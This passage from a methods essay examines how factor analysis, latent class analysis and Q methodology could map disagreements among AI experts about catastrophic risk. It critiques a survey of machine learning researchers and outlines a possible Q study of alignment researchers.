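In the fourth step, rotation, the researcher chooses a set of loadings. With two or more factors, infinitely many sets fit the correlations equally well. The table shows two of them for four invented items.

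| Item | Factor 1, unrotated | Factor 2, unrotated | Factor 1, rotated | Factor 2, rotated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alignment is very hard | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.14 |
| AI systems will deceive their developers | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.14 |
| AI progress will be sudden | 0.60 | −0.40 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| One company will be far ahead | 0.60 | −0.40 | 0.14 | 0.71 |

Both versions imply a correlation of 0.52 between the first two items, 0.52 between the last two, and 0.20 for every other pair, so the data can't show which version is true. The unrotated version suggests that people differ mainly in how alarmed they are, and secondarily in whether alignment or sudden progress alarms them more. The rotated version suggests two separate disputes, one about alignment and one about the pace of progress. Researchers usually prefer the rotated version for convenience, because each item has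 a high loading on only one factor, which makes the factors easier to interpret.

Researchers can also choose a rotation that allows the factors to correlate. Graziotin et al. recommend this for behavioural research because attitudes are seldom independent. It seems better for beliefs about AI too.

Finally, someone has to name the factors by looking at which items have high loadings and guessing what they have in common. The guess can be wrong because items can load together for reasons other than their topic, such as their wording. *Latent Profiles of Self-Reported Patient Privacy Protection Practices Among Hospital Healthcare Workers* (2026) found two factors that looked like privacy and security. But most of the privacy items used reversed wording and the security items did not, so the factors may partly reflect how people respond to reversed wording.

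The number of respondents a factor analysis needs depends on how much of each item's variance the factors account for. Graziotin et al. cite a common recommendation of at least 300, which has little evidence behind it. They also cite simulations in which 60 people were enough when the factors accounted for at least 60% of each item's variance, but 100 to 200 were needed when they accounted for about 50%. For items with loadings around 0.6, the factors account for only 36% of the variance, so a sample of about 100 would be small.

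### One spectrum or two camps

Suppose researchers answer five questions about AI risk, and each question has a loading of 0.6 on a single trait, general concern about AI. The trait varies smoothly, and most people are near the middle. The answers to any two questions then correlate at 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36.

Now suppose there is no such spectrum. Half of the researchers belong to a worried camp and half to an unworried one. Within each camp, answers to different questions are independent, and the answers to each question have a standard deviation of 1. The camps' averages are 1.5 apart on every question, so each is 0.75 from the overall average. This adds 0.75² = 0.5625 to the variance of each question, for a total of 1.5625, and creates a covariance of 0.5625 between every two questions. The correlation is 0.5625 / 1.5625, which is again 0.36.

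A factor analysis would find one factor with loadings of 0.6 in both cases. More generally, *On the relation between the linear factor model and the latent profile model* (Halpin, Dolan and colleagues, 2011) describes it as well known that models with continuous factors and models with separate groups can imply the same pattern of variances and covariances. So correlations alone cannot show that a field has split into camps.

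The individual answers contain more information. If opinion lies on a spectrum, the totals of each person's five answers form a single hump. If there are two camps, their average totals are 7.5 apart, and the standard deviation within each camp is √5, or about 2.2. The camps are therefore about 3.4 standard deviations apart, far enough to produce two humps, with roughly half as many people at the midpoint as at either peak. A single question would not show this, because the camps are only 1.5 standard deviations apart on each question and overlap so much that they form one hump.

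Taxometric analysis is a set of methods for testing whether people fall into distinct groups or along a spectrum. In *On the structure of psychoeducational constructs*, Stamovlasis, Vaiopoulou and colleagues (2025) compare real data with simulated groups and simulated spectrums, and calculate an index from 0 to 1. Values below 0.4 suggest a spectrum, values above 0.6 suggest groups, and values in between are ambiguous. Self-efficacy among about 2,000 students scored 0.18, a clear spectrum. Readiness to teach science and technology subjects among 494 teachers scored 0.45, which is ambiguous. They recommend groups at least 1.25 standard deviations apart on each item and at least 300 respondents, so a survey of AI experts would have to be fairly large.

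Cluster analysis sorts people instead of items, grouping those whose answers are close. Many clustering programs produce as many clusters as the researcher requests, so if the answers form a smooth spectrum, requesting two clusters just splits it into upper and lower halves.

Latent class analysis assumes that the hidden variable is a category, while factor analysis assumes it is continuous. *An introduction and tutorial to model-based clustering in education* (2023) uses this distinction to sort related methods, including latent profile analysis, which is the version of latent class analysis for numerical answers. Unlike simple cluster analysis, latent class analysis gives each person a probability of belonging to each class, which is partly why *Mental health in children with and without disabilities* used it. Researchers can also check how well different numbers of classes fit, but the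 answer may depend on the check. In *The Latent Structure of Autistic Traits*, one test supported five classes and another criterion supported seven.

Even a good fit doesn't prove that the classes are real. The survey of hospital workers yielded three profiles of people, but a single factor fitted the same answers slightly better, and two factors fitted better still. It is sensible to fit both class and factor models and compare them. Q methodology is a different approach that factors people instead of items.

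### The tool and agent worldviews

Field emailed 1,090 people and got 111 responses, a rate of about 10%. Most of the people contacted had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Field also contacted around 100 PhD students, about 20 LinkedIn connections, and AI safety researchers from the Cambridge ERA:AI fellowship, which funded the survey. About 66% of respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry, and about 9% were AI safety researchers, most of whom came from the fellowship.

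To decide what to ask, Field transcribed 42 interviews in which Vael Gates had presented AI experts with arguments for existential risk. Field used the language model Claude to extract the main objections and counterarguments, and turned the top nine into statements. Respondents rated each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table shortens the statements and gives average ratings in its last three columns.

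| Statement | All who agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| 2. Some AIs may have welfare that matters | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| 3. Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| 4. Future AIs will be tools without goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| 5. Catastrophic risks are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
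| 6. We can always turn off misbehaving AIs | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| 7. Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| 8. Safety work often wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| 9. Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Field's "tool" worldview combines statements 4, 5 and 6, and the "agent" worldview combines 7 and 9. People who wanted AGI soon tended to hold the tool beliefs. They gave the off-switch statement an average of 3.4, compared with 1.8 among those who never wanted anyone to build AGI.

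These worldviews are two clusters that Field saw in a network of beliefs, not the result of a factor analysis or a cluster analysis of people. Field linked two beliefs in the network if their correlation was at least 0.25 and statistically significant. The network included only the statements with the strongest correlations, so it was bound to look well connected.

A correlation of 0.25 is also fairly weak. In the invented Group A, the two beliefs correlated at 0.8, and 90 of the 100 members gave matching answers. At 0.25, only about 62 would match, compared with 50 by chance. Some of Field's correlations were stronger than this minimum, but a line could stay in the network even if people mixed beliefs from both worldviews quite often.

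If 43% of the experts thought catastrophic risks were overstated and 77% thought researchers should be concerned about them, at least 20% held both the first view, a tool belief, and the second, an agent belief. The two are compatible, since a person can think that a risk deserves attention and is also exaggerated.

Field's rule for drawing lines may have made the worldviews look more separate than they were. Taken literally, a minimum correlation of 0.25 excludes negative correlations, such as the one expected between statements 5 and 9. Two ends of a single spectrum would then appear as two clusters, with nothing to show that they were opposites. A factor analysis could treat them as one factor, with positive loadings for the tool statements and negative loadings for the agent statements.

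It is still possible that AI experts form two camps. Field could test this by reverse-scoring the agent statements, adding up each person's answers, and checking whether the distribution of totals has one peak or two. Two clear peaks among 111 people would suggest two camps, though the sample is well below the size that Stamovlasis and colleagues recommend.

The group averages are more useful for finding possible cruxes because they show which beliefs separate safety researchers from everyone else. Safety researchers and academics differed by 1.64 points on the off-switch statement but by only 0.36 on the statement about self-preservation drives, even though that idea is central to the agent worldview. The two groups may therefore disagree less about whether AI systems will resist control than about whether people could stop them.

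These averages come from very few people, however. The shares Field reports for each career are consistent with 86 answers, eight of them from safety researchers, and the averages for safety researchers are consistent with only seven. If one of the seven had answered 5 instead of 1, the group's average would have been 0.57 higher. A change of that size could eliminate the small gap over self-preservation or, in the other direction, more than double it, but it could not close the gap over the off switch.

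In the table, safety researchers rated the statement about AI welfare a full point higher than academics did, which contradicts Field's claim that this statement is also common ground, with similar support in every group. It stands out because answers to it hardly correlated with the other beliefs.

### Does scepticism come from unfamiliarity?

Field suspected that many sceptics had not come across the main ideas in AI safety. Respondents rated how well they knew four AI safety terms, including instrumental convergence, the idea that different goals lead to similar means. Of the respondents, 21% knew this term well or fairly well, about 16% knew a little about it, and 63% had either never heard of it or only heard of it. The abstract of Field's paper wrongly states that only 21% had heard of it.

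Respondents who knew the term better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, with a correlation of −0.23. In the conclusion, Field calls the link between unfamiliarity and low concern strong, but this correlation accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers. If all 111 people answered both questions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.40 to −0.05.

The handful of safety researchers could account for most of this correlation. On average, they rated "overstated" about 1.7 points lower than everyone else did. If they also knew the term well, and the others averaged about 1 on Field's familiarity scale from 0 to 4, those two gaps alone would produce a correlation of roughly −0.2, even if familiarity made no difference among academics and engineers. Most of the safety researchers came from a fellowship on AI safety, so they very likely knew the term.

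Another of Field's comparisons holds up better. Among those who knew the term "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people), 15%, or about 4 of 26, agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest. The seven safety researchers' average of 1.29 is too low for any of them to have agreed. Leaving out those seven would give about 4 of 19, or 21%, which is still well below 41%. So there may be a real link outside the safety field, although 19 people are too few to be confident.

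Even if the link between knowing AI safety terms and worrying about AI is real, the worry could come first. People who worry about AI have a reason to read about AI safety, and the most worried may take jobs in it and learn its vocabulary there. An interest in the distant future could also lead people both to learn the terms and to worry. Field's respondents answered everything in one sitting, so the survey can't distinguish these explanations from the one Field prefers.

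Self-selection could also exaggerate the link between knowledge and worry. Experts who know the safety literature and find it alarming have more reason to fill in Field's emailed survey than those who know it and think it is nonsense. Field acknowledges the general problem and suggests that separating academics, industry staff and safety researchers partly reduces it, but the same selection could happen among academics alone.

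Knowing a term is also an imperfect measure of knowing the idea. 63% had little or no familiarity with "instrumental convergence", but 51% agreed that advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control, so at least 14% accepted much of the idea despite little or no familiarity with the term. Likewise, at least 40% were unfamiliar with the term but thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

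Some of the sceptics' written comments look like disagreement with the premises. One respondent argued that current language models have no intrinsic motivations or objectives. Another objected to extrapolating from trends on a graph because a trend can level off. Both respondents understood the arguments they were answering, and learning more terminology would not obviously change their minds. Field published only a selection of comments, so it's unclear from them how common such objections are.

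The best evidence on causation should come from an experiment that was part of the survey. Field randomly assigned each respondent one of four short readings:

- an excerpt by Stuart Russell, summarising fears about alignment
- Bill Joy's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, a warning that focuses on other technologies
- part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which presents a vivid scenario of the near future
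- a WIRED article about preventing malicious uses of AI, which served as the control because it mentions neither AGI nor existential risk.

Respondents rated the nine statements before and after reading. If unfamiliarity causes scepticism, those who read about alignment should have become more concerned than those who read the WIRED article. Respondents found Russell's excerpt the most convincing, and concern rose slightly overall, but Field found no clear effect of any reading.

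This is a problem for the unfamiliarity explanation, but not a serious one, because the experiment could have detected only large effects. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 per text. If Field had compared only the final answers for two of the texts, they would have had to differ by about one point on the five-point scale to give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Comparing each person's answers before and after is more sensitive, but a text that takes less than five minutes to read may still be too short to have a detectable effect. Dropout is also a concern, because the remaining answers would be biased if the readings annoyed some sceptics into leaving. Field lost more than a fifth of participants before the last third of the survey, whereas AI Impacts reports that 95% of participants in its 2023 survey reached the final page.

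Field explains the small effects differently, suggesting that people's worldviews are robust and that they may be defensive about them. That fits poorly with the claim that scepticism comes mostly from unfamiliarity, because teaching people a few missing concepts should then reduce their scepticism, whereas it would have little effect on people who resist new arguments. Both explanations could be partly true. A better test would be to randomly assign researchers to a substantial course on AI safety and ask for their views some months later.

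Later work has cited the survey for more than it found. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) credits Field with showing that differences in exposure to safety ideas partly explain experts' disagreement about P(doom), and with identifying "two polarized camps", one with a low P(doom) and one with a high one. Despite its title, Field's paper reports no P(doom) estimates from its respondents. It shows a weak link between exposure and concern, and the pattern it finds among beliefs would look much the same without any camps.

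### Six scales chosen in advance

A 2026 pilot quiz, *Survey: Mapping AI beliefs across six dimensions*, places each person on six scales rather than sorting people into camps. Its designers modelled it on political quizzes such as 8values, and it takes five to ten minutes. One scale covers whether artificial systems could ever be conscious.

The designers based these six scales on topics where experts disagree and did not estimate them from data. Their announcement mentions no factor analysis. That is a reasonable way to start a pilot, but people who disagree about six topics don't necessarily differ in six separate ways. If the scales for alignment and existential risk correlated at 0.9, for instance, the quiz would be measuring nearly the same thing twice.

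Field's results give some reason to keep the consciousness scale separate, since opinions about AI welfare, a closely related subject, hardly correlated with opinions about risk. For the other scales, the designers could run a parallel analysis on answers to individual questions once enough people have taken the quiz. They would also need to ask respondents about their backgrounds, because they advertised the quiz on LessWrong, where readers have seen many of the same arguments. Two beliefs that correlate among those readers may be nearly unrelated among machine learning researchers in general.

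## Q methodology, which groups people by how they rank statements

Q methodology is used to find people who think alike, rather than beliefs that go together as in Field's survey. William Stephenson, a psychologist and physicist who was an assistant to Charles Spearman, proposed it in a 1935 letter to *Nature*, *Technique of Factor Analysis*. Factor analysts normally gave several tests to a group of people and correlated the tests. Stephenson suggested inverting this by having several people each score a collection of essays, pictures or other material, then correlating the people's scores with one another.

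If researchers swap the rows and columns of an ordinary survey table to correlate people instead of variables, the results can depend on the units. For example, if the table records heights in centimetres and weights in kilograms, the correlation between two people depends on that choice of units. Q researchers avoid this by asking participants to rank statements against each other, so that every statement is measured in the same unit. Zabala, in *qmethod*, calls this unit psychological significance, meaning how strongly each statement engages the person.

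### Collecting and sorting the statements

The researcher starts with the "concourse", everything people say about the topic in interviews, articles and arguments. Brown (1993) took one from an online discussion of Q methodology itself in *A Primer on Q Methodology*. The researcher then picks a smaller set from the concourse, usually 40 to 80 statements. To keep the set balanced, the researcher can sort the concourse into categories and take the same number of statements from each. Brown describes a design that crosses two kinds of comment with three intellectual traditions and takes eight statements from each of the six combinations, for a total of 48.

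The researcher also picks participants for variety rather than to represent the population. Even studies of public opinion rarely use more than 50 people. Each participant reads all the statements, divides them into three piles (agree, disagree and the rest), and then spreads them over a grid with a fixed number of places in each column. The finished ranking is called a Q-sort. Where possible, the researcher then interviews the participant, mainly about the statements at the two ends of the grid, though Brown notes that the ones in the middle can be revealing too, because the person cared so little about them.

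### Three researchers and nine statements

Suppose the two invented researchers, Omar and the less pessimistic Ruth, and their colleague Lena each sort nine statements into a grid. Its five columns run from −2 (most disagree) to +2 (most agree) and hold 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1 statements.

| Statement | Omar | Lena | Ruth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alignment is very hard | +2 | +1 | 0 |
| AI systems will deceive their developers | +1 | +2 | −1 |
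| Governments should pause AI development | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| AI progress will be sudden | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Competition between companies is the main danger | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Theory will help more than experiments | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Misuse worries me more than misalignment | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Experiments on today's models will help with later ones | −1 | −1 | +2 |
| AI systems can do most of the alignment research | −2 | −2 | +1 |

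The fixed grid makes the arithmetic easy. Every sort adds up to 0 and its squares add up to 12, so the correlation between two people depends only on *D*, the difference between their scores for each statement:

$$r = 1 - \frac{\sum D^2}{24}$$

Omar and Lena differ by one point on each of two statements, so their squared differences add up to 2 and their correlation is 0.92. The sum for Omar and Ruth is 36, and their correlation is −0.50.

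Two people who shuffled the cards at random would also get some correlation. Its standard error is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the number of statements, *n*. A common rule, which corresponds to the 1% significance level, counts a loading as significant only if it is larger than

$$\frac{2.58}{\sqrt{n}}$$

With nine statements, the threshold is 0.86. By this standard, the disagreement between Omar and Ruth could easily be chance, although they put the statement about experiments three columns apart. The correlation between Omar and Lena is above the threshold only because their sorts differ by a single swap between neighbouring columns. A second such swap would lower it to 0.83.

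This is why real studies use more statements. The threshold is 0.47 with 30 statements, as in *Patterns of perspectives on fall-prevention beliefs by community-dwelling older adults*, and about 0.37 with 49. Field's survey had nine statements, so correlating its respondents with each other would lead to the same problem as in this example, even if they had used a grid.

Two people can pass the threshold without thinking very much alike. At a correlation of 0.37, their sorts share only about 14% of their variance.

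### From correlations to viewpoints

The researcher next extracts factors from the correlations between people's sorts, using principal component analysis or the older centroid method, which gives similar results. A person's loading on a factor is the correlation between their sort and that factor. People with high loadings on the same factor ranked the statements similarly.

Loadings can also be negative, meaning that the person's sort is closer to a mirror image of the factor. Two opposed camps may therefore appear as one factor with two ends. For example, in Brown's demonstration, Brown sorted 20 statements about Q methodology ten times, once from Brown's own point of view and nine times as other people or schools of thought might have. One factor had Brown and Stephenson at one end and conventional textbooks at the other. If Aaronson's "Orthodox" and "Reform" researchers disagreed about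 everything but cared about the same things, a Q study would probably find one two-ended factor rather than two factors.

After rotating the factors, the researcher decides which people define each one. The usual rule, which Zabala gives, is that a person's loading must be significant and its square must be larger than the sum of the squares of their other loadings. Someone with loadings of 0.60 and 0.50 qualifies for the first factor, because 0.36 is more than 0.25, but someone with 0.60, 0.45 and 0.45 does not, because the two smaller squares add up to 0.41. This rule makes the viewpoints easier to tell apart by leaving out people in between, so a Q factor is no better evidence of separate camps than a factor in an ordinary survey.

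The researcher then combines the defining sorts into a composite sort, which shows how a typical holder of the viewpoint would rank the statements. People with higher loadings count for more. If *f* is the loading, the weight is

$$w = \frac{f}{1 - f^2}$$

Suppose Omar and Lena, in an analysis with many other participants, define a factor with loadings of 0.95 and 0.90. Omar's weight is 9.74 and Lena's is 4.74, so a small difference in loadings gives Omar about twice the influence. "Alignment is very hard" has a weighted total of about 24, and the statement about deception has about 19. The composite therefore ranks alignment difficulty first and is identical to Omar's sort. When only two people define a factor, the viewpoint it describes may be little more than one person's opinion.

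A standard formula estimates how reliable the composite is when *p* people define it:

$$r_c = \frac{0.8\,p}{1 + 0.8\,(p - 1)}$$

The 0.8 is the correlation Q researchers expect between two sorts by the same person. The formula gives a reliability of 0.89 for two people and 0.96 for six. If the statement scores have a standard deviation of 1, their standard error is the square root of 1 minus the reliability, which is 0.33 for two people and 0.20 for six. Researchers use these errors to decide which statements distinguish one viewpoint from another. A statement's scores on a two-person factor and a six-person factor must be about 0.76 apart to differ significantly at the 5% level.

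Researchers often apply the standard reliability formula more widely than its inventor intended. Stephenson (1978), in *A Note on Estimating Standard Errors of Factor Scores in Q Method*, recommended it for sets of about 50 statements, when six to eight people define the factor with loadings of 0.60 to 0.70. The formula depends only on the number of people on a factor, not on how well they agree. A more cautious formula in the same article gave one two-person factor a reliability of 0.75 instead of 0.89.

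### Software researchers and rapid reviews

The closest parallel to a study of alignment researchers is a study of software engineering researchers, who disagreed about a question of method in their own field. A systematic review follows strict rules for finding and assessing all the evidence on a question, and can take a year. A rapid review omits or simplifies some of the steps to give practitioners an answer within weeks. *Software Engineering Research Community Viewpoints on Rapid Reviews* (Cartaxo, Pinto and colleagues, 2019) asked 37 researchers to sort 50 statements about rapid reviews on a grid from −3 to +3. It found four viewpoints, defined by 12, 8, 6 and 4 people. The table gives shortened versions of six statements and their places in the composite sorts.

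| Statement | Unconvinced (12) | Enthusiastic (8) | Picky (6) | Pragmatic (4) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I need more research before deciding how I feel | +1 | −1 | 0 | −2 |
| Rapid reviews can be valid despite methodological concessions | +2 | +1 | −2 | +1 |
| A rapid review is better than no evidence | +2 | +2 | −1 | +2 |
| Rapid reviews are "quick and dirty" systematic reviews | −2 | −3 | −3 | 0 |
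| Rapid reviews need minimum standards of conduct | +2 | +3 | +2 | 0 |
| There should be a single method for rapid reviews | 0 | +1 | −3 | −3 |

The description "quick and dirty" did not separate supporters of rapid reviews from critics. The picky researchers, who were the most sceptical, rejected it as firmly as the enthusiasts did. They differed from the other groups in doubting whether rapid reviews are valid and whether they are better than nothing. A poll on whether people support rapid reviews would have put the pragmatists and the enthusiasts together, because both were favourable, but the pragmatists cared much less about minimum standards.

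Statements about alignment could behave the same way. People who disagree about much else might react similarly to the most quotable ones, such as "we are all going to die".

The unconvinced group may want more evidence because its members are unfamiliar with rapid reviews, a possibility that Field's survey also raised. Only one of the 12 members had heard of rapid reviews before, compared with 7 of the 18 people who defined the other viewpoints. The rest had just read a summary as part of the study. If unfamiliarity explains the group's view, the largest viewpoint could disappear once people learn more. Cartaxo and colleagues had no later data to check this.

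The number of viewpoints depended partly on judgement. Solutions with three to six factors all met Cartaxo and colleagues' numerical criteria. They chose four, rejecting five and six because the extra factors had few or no distinguishing statements, and three because it lost a viewpoint they considered theoretically important. These reasons are sensible, but another team could have chosen differently. One of the criteria, a reliability of at least 0.8, cannot exclude anything, because the standard formula gives exactly 0.8 when one person defines a factor and more when several do.

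A Q study therefore could not settle whether alignment researchers have two main viewpoints, as Aaronson proposed, or five, as Ngo did, but it could show that some proposed groupings are wrong. If Ngo's prosaic and Constellation researchers loaded on the same factor however many factors the analyst kept, there would be little reason to separate them.

### Engineers' views of AI and a set of moral statements

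A July 2026 study, *Typology of civil engineers’ mental model about artificial intelligence*, is closer in subject but weaker as evidence. Feili, Rajabi Shabankareh and colleagues (2026) had 11 civil engineers sort 31 statements about AI in their profession, and reported three viewpoints. The "concerned-hopeful" engineers wanted simple interfaces and clear statements of uncertainty, and thought relying on AI might weaken engineers' judgement. The "black-box" engineers agreed most strongly that complex algorithms are opaque. The "results-oriented" engineers emphasised analysing large datasets and saving time and money.

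Six engineers defined the first viewpoint (concerned-hopeful), three defined the second and two defined the third. Feili and colleagues cite a guideline that each viewpoint needs four to six people, so 11 participants were enough for at most two viewpoints. One of the six engineers who defined the first viewpoint had loadings of 0.51, 0.45 and 0.42 on the three factors, and would have failed the usual test for defining any of them.

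The label "results-oriented" is doubtful as well. Among the statements that the two engineers it describes disagreed with most were those about AI's usefulness for managing risk and for predicting how long structures last. They ranked a statement about letting engineers give feedback to AI systems very highly, but it does not appear in the published list of 31. The significance threshold is based on 32 statements, so the list may be missing one.

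Two features of the design matter for a similar study of alignment researchers. The engineers could put as many cards as they liked in each column, so they didn't have to choose between statements. Many of the statements were also about engineers in general, such as "Some engineers see AI as a threat to their professional roles." An engineer could agree or disagree with this whether or not they felt threatened themselves. AE Studio's respondents described their own views quite differently from those they attributed to the alignment community, so the way people sort statements about what "researchers" believe would be a poor guide to their own beliefs.

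*Beyond Value Benchmarks* by Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026) got steadier results with a much larger set of statements. The study compared human values with those of language models and was not about AI risk. In it, 35 people from 22 countries sorted 140 moral statements into nine columns. Their rankings produced three viewpoints: "empathic protection", which 22 people defined, "civic decency" (8) and "liberty and accountability" (5).

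Zheng and colleagues repeated the analysis 35 times, leaving out a different person each time. The resulting viewpoints correlated with the original ones at averages of 0.997, 0.981 and 0.950, and the average was lowest for the viewpoint with the fewest people. So no single participant created any of the viewpoints. But Zheng and colleagues used the same 140 statements and almost the same people each time, and they expect that other samples, languages or statements might give a different structure.

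With 140 statements, the significance threshold also falls to 0.22, so a person could count as significantly tied to a viewpoint that accounts for only 5% of the variance in their sort. More statements make weak resemblances easier to detect, but the analyst still has to decide whether they are strong enough to matter.

### What a forced ranking reveals and hides

Ordinary surveys let people agree with every statement. For example, some of Field's experts thought both that catastrophic risks were overstated and that researchers should be concerned about them. Their ratings don't show which opinion matters more to them. A grid with one place at the top would make them choose. This makes a Q-sort more like the UCL question about what worries people most than a request for the probability of extinction, but a Q-sort covers dozens of concerns instead of one.

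Forced choices hide how high each researcher's estimates are, which is a serious drawback when the subject is P(doom). Suppose nine statements each describe a way for AI to cause a catastrophe. One researcher puts the most likely at 40% and the least likely at 1%, and another gives every statement exactly a tenth of the first researcher's probability. If both rank the statements by probability, their sorts will be identical and will correlate at 1. Q methodology would assign them the same viewpoint, although one thinks each catastrophe is ten times as likely as the other does.

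Letting people place cards freely would not solve this, because a correlation does not reflect differences in people's average scores. Including reassuring statements as well as alarming ones would help, since pessimists would rank the alarming ones higher and optimists would do the reverse. But two people with P(doom)s of 30% and 95% might both rank every alarming statement above every reassuring one, in which case the sort would not show how far apart they are.

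The ranking also need not follow probability, so a score of 0 doesn't mean a probability of 50%. Someone may be certain that AI companies are competing and place that statement at 0 because it seems too obvious to be interesting. Another person may give deceptive AI a 20% chance and put it at the top because so much depends on it.

Small samples are often an advantage in a field with only a few leading figures. Four people were enough for Cartaxo and colleagues to describe the pragmatic viewpoint, which a survey average might have hidden. But Q researchers usually require at least two people with significant loadings on a factor, so a view that only one participant holds cannot become a separate viewpoint. Seven of the 37 software researchers defined none of the four viewpoints. If a study of alignment recruited only one person from MIRI, it might omit a position that has shaped the debate.

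### Critics and practitioners

Kampen and Tamás (2014) concluded in *Overly ambitious* that Q methodology doesn't provide the insight into subjectivity that it promises, and doesn't deal adequately with threats to the validity of more modest claims. Brown, Danielson and van Exel (2014) defended the method in *Overly ambitious critics and the Medici Effect* on several points, including the forced grid, the number of participants and researcher bias. Brown's earlier primer explains the practitioners' reasoning on most of these points.

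Practitioners accept that a Q study cannot estimate how common a viewpoint is. Brown calls this "nose-counting" and considers it best left to surveys. The 12 unconvinced software researchers were 32% of the participants in Cartaxo and colleagues' study, but that percentage may not hold for software researchers in general, because only 3.3% of the people successfully emailed took part and the study aimed for diversity. It seems sensible to do as Zabala suggests and use the results of a Q study to develop a short test that could identify the viewpoints in a larger population.

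Brown argues that adding participants would have almost no effect on the composite sorts. This is plausible for a viewpoint defined by 22 people, but not for one defined by two. *Factor Stability, Number of Significant Loadings, and Interpretation* notes that when few people define a factor, each additional person changes it a lot. In *Bootstrapping Q Methodology to Improve the Understanding of Human Perspectives*, Zabala and Pascual (2016) report that Fairweather reanalysed parts of the samples from three Q studies and found that the interpretation could change remarkably if there were more than two factors or if a factor had few highly representative people. Zabala and Pascual propose drawing many random resamples of the participants and repeating the analysis on each to show how uncertain every statement's position is.

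Brown also says that the shape of the grid is arbitrary and doesn't affect the statistical analysis. Zheng and colleagues provide some indirect support for this. They had language models rank all 140 statements from first to last, then compared the models with people twice, once using the full rankings and once using the nine columns. The two comparisons put the models in much the same order, with correlations of about 0.85. Reducing a ranking to columns seems to lose little information, at least with that many statements.

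The choice of statements is harder to defend. In *Evaluation of Environmental Policy with Q Methodology*, Lovett, Takshe and Kamkar say that using participants' own words avoids some of the bias from a researcher's wording, but that the researcher can reintroduce bias by selecting among them. Brown replies that the statements are not a standardised test, because participants give them meaning as they sort. That is a good reply to the worry that people interpret a statement differently, especially if they are interviewed afterwards, but it doesn't address opinions missing from the set. Cartaxo and colleagues reused statements from a medical study with small adjustments, so an objection specific to software engineering had little chance of appearing. Feili and colleagues took their statements from academic literature rather than from engineers.

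Rotation gives the analyst the most freedom. Brown suspected that two of the ten sorts in the demonstration belonged together, and turned the axes by about 70 degrees so that one axis passed between them. The loadings of Brown's own sort changed from −0.75 and 0.46 to 0.18 and 0.86, although the two factors together fitted that sort as well as before. An analyst of the alignment debate could likewise rotate the factors so that one ran through Yudkowsky's sort or Christiano's, and so describe everybody by their distance from whichever of the two the analyst chose.

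Practitioners regard this as a way to explore hunches. Brown notes that a conventional rotation would have given essentially the same result in the demonstration, but that the two approaches often differ considerably, which is a good reason to report both.

Even a conventional rotation depends on how many factors the analyst keeps. In the online discussion *loadings based factor retention criteria and some new alternatives* (2016), a Q researcher worries that some rules for choosing this number are circular, because they depend on the rotated loadings, which the researcher cannot calculate without first choosing the number. Parallel analysis, which Zheng and colleagues used, avoids this problem because it comes before any rotation.

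Consensus between viewpoints also needs careful interpretation. Zabala and Pascual point out that people may rank a statement similarly because it is ambiguous, or because it is taboo and nobody wants to take a position. Alignment researchers at competing companies, for example, might all put a statement about their employers' recklessness near the middle of the grid to avoid taking a position on a taboo subject.

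### What a study of alignment researchers would need

None of the three studies asked people how dangerous advanced AI is. A study of alignment researchers could take its statements from existing arguments, such as the comments under Aaronson's post and the interviews by Gates and McLean. A balanced set might cover six topics: alignment difficulty, the speed of progress, deception, misuse, competition and research strategy. Four alarming and four reassuring statements on each topic would make 48, and the threshold for a significant factor loading would be 0.37. Each statement should express a single belief, unlike some of Aaronson's contrasts, which combine several.

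Ngo's five clusters would be useful for choosing whom to recruit. Six people from each cluster, plus six who doubt the whole problem, would make 36 participants and give each group a chance of being large enough for the reliability formula as Stephenson intended it. The results would not have to match Ngo's clusters, because the analysis uses only the sorts.

Participants would probably have to be recruited personally. The software researchers' task took about 45 minutes, and few of the people emailed were willing to do it. Having language models sort the statements for people who decline would be a poor substitute. When Zheng and colleagues reworded their instructions to GPT-5.1, its average rankings under the different wordings correlated at only 0.10 to 0.30, depending on a setting that controls how random the model's answers are.

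The analysts should decide how they will choose the number of factors and the rotation before they see the data, and publish every sort so that others can try alternatives. They should also ask each participant separately for a P(doom), a probability that alignment will fail, and a timeline. If Ngo's prosaic and Constellation researchers sorted the statements differently but gave similar probabilities, their disagreement would seem to be about research rather than the danger.

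A second round of sorting could help find cruxes. Q researchers sometimes ask participants to sort the statements as another person would, and they could also ask for a sort under an assumption. Omar might sort the nine statements again, assuming that existing methods are enough to align superintelligence. If he moved "Governments should pause AI development" from +1 to −2, alignment difficulty would probably be a crux for his support of a pause. If he left the statement where it was, his support would seem to rest on something else, perhaps concern about misuse or competition between companies. Omar could be wrong about how he would react. The grid also makes the result harder to interpret, because one statement can only move down if another moves up, so the interviewer would have to ask which moves he meant.

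## What these methods found among philosophers and conservationists

Researchers have used factor analysis and Q methodology on a larger scale in philosophy and nature conservation than in AI safety. Both fields had familiar names for their camps before anyone collected the data, so the results show whether such camps appear in people's answers.

### Which philosophical beliefs go together

In November 2009, David Bourget and David Chalmers invited all 1,972 regular faculty members of 99 leading philosophy departments to answer 30 questions, such as "God: theism or atheism?" About 47% (931 people) responded. They could accept a view, lean toward it, or give another answer such as "agnostic". Nearly all the departments were in English-speaking countries, and the questions came from the analytic tradition that dominates there.

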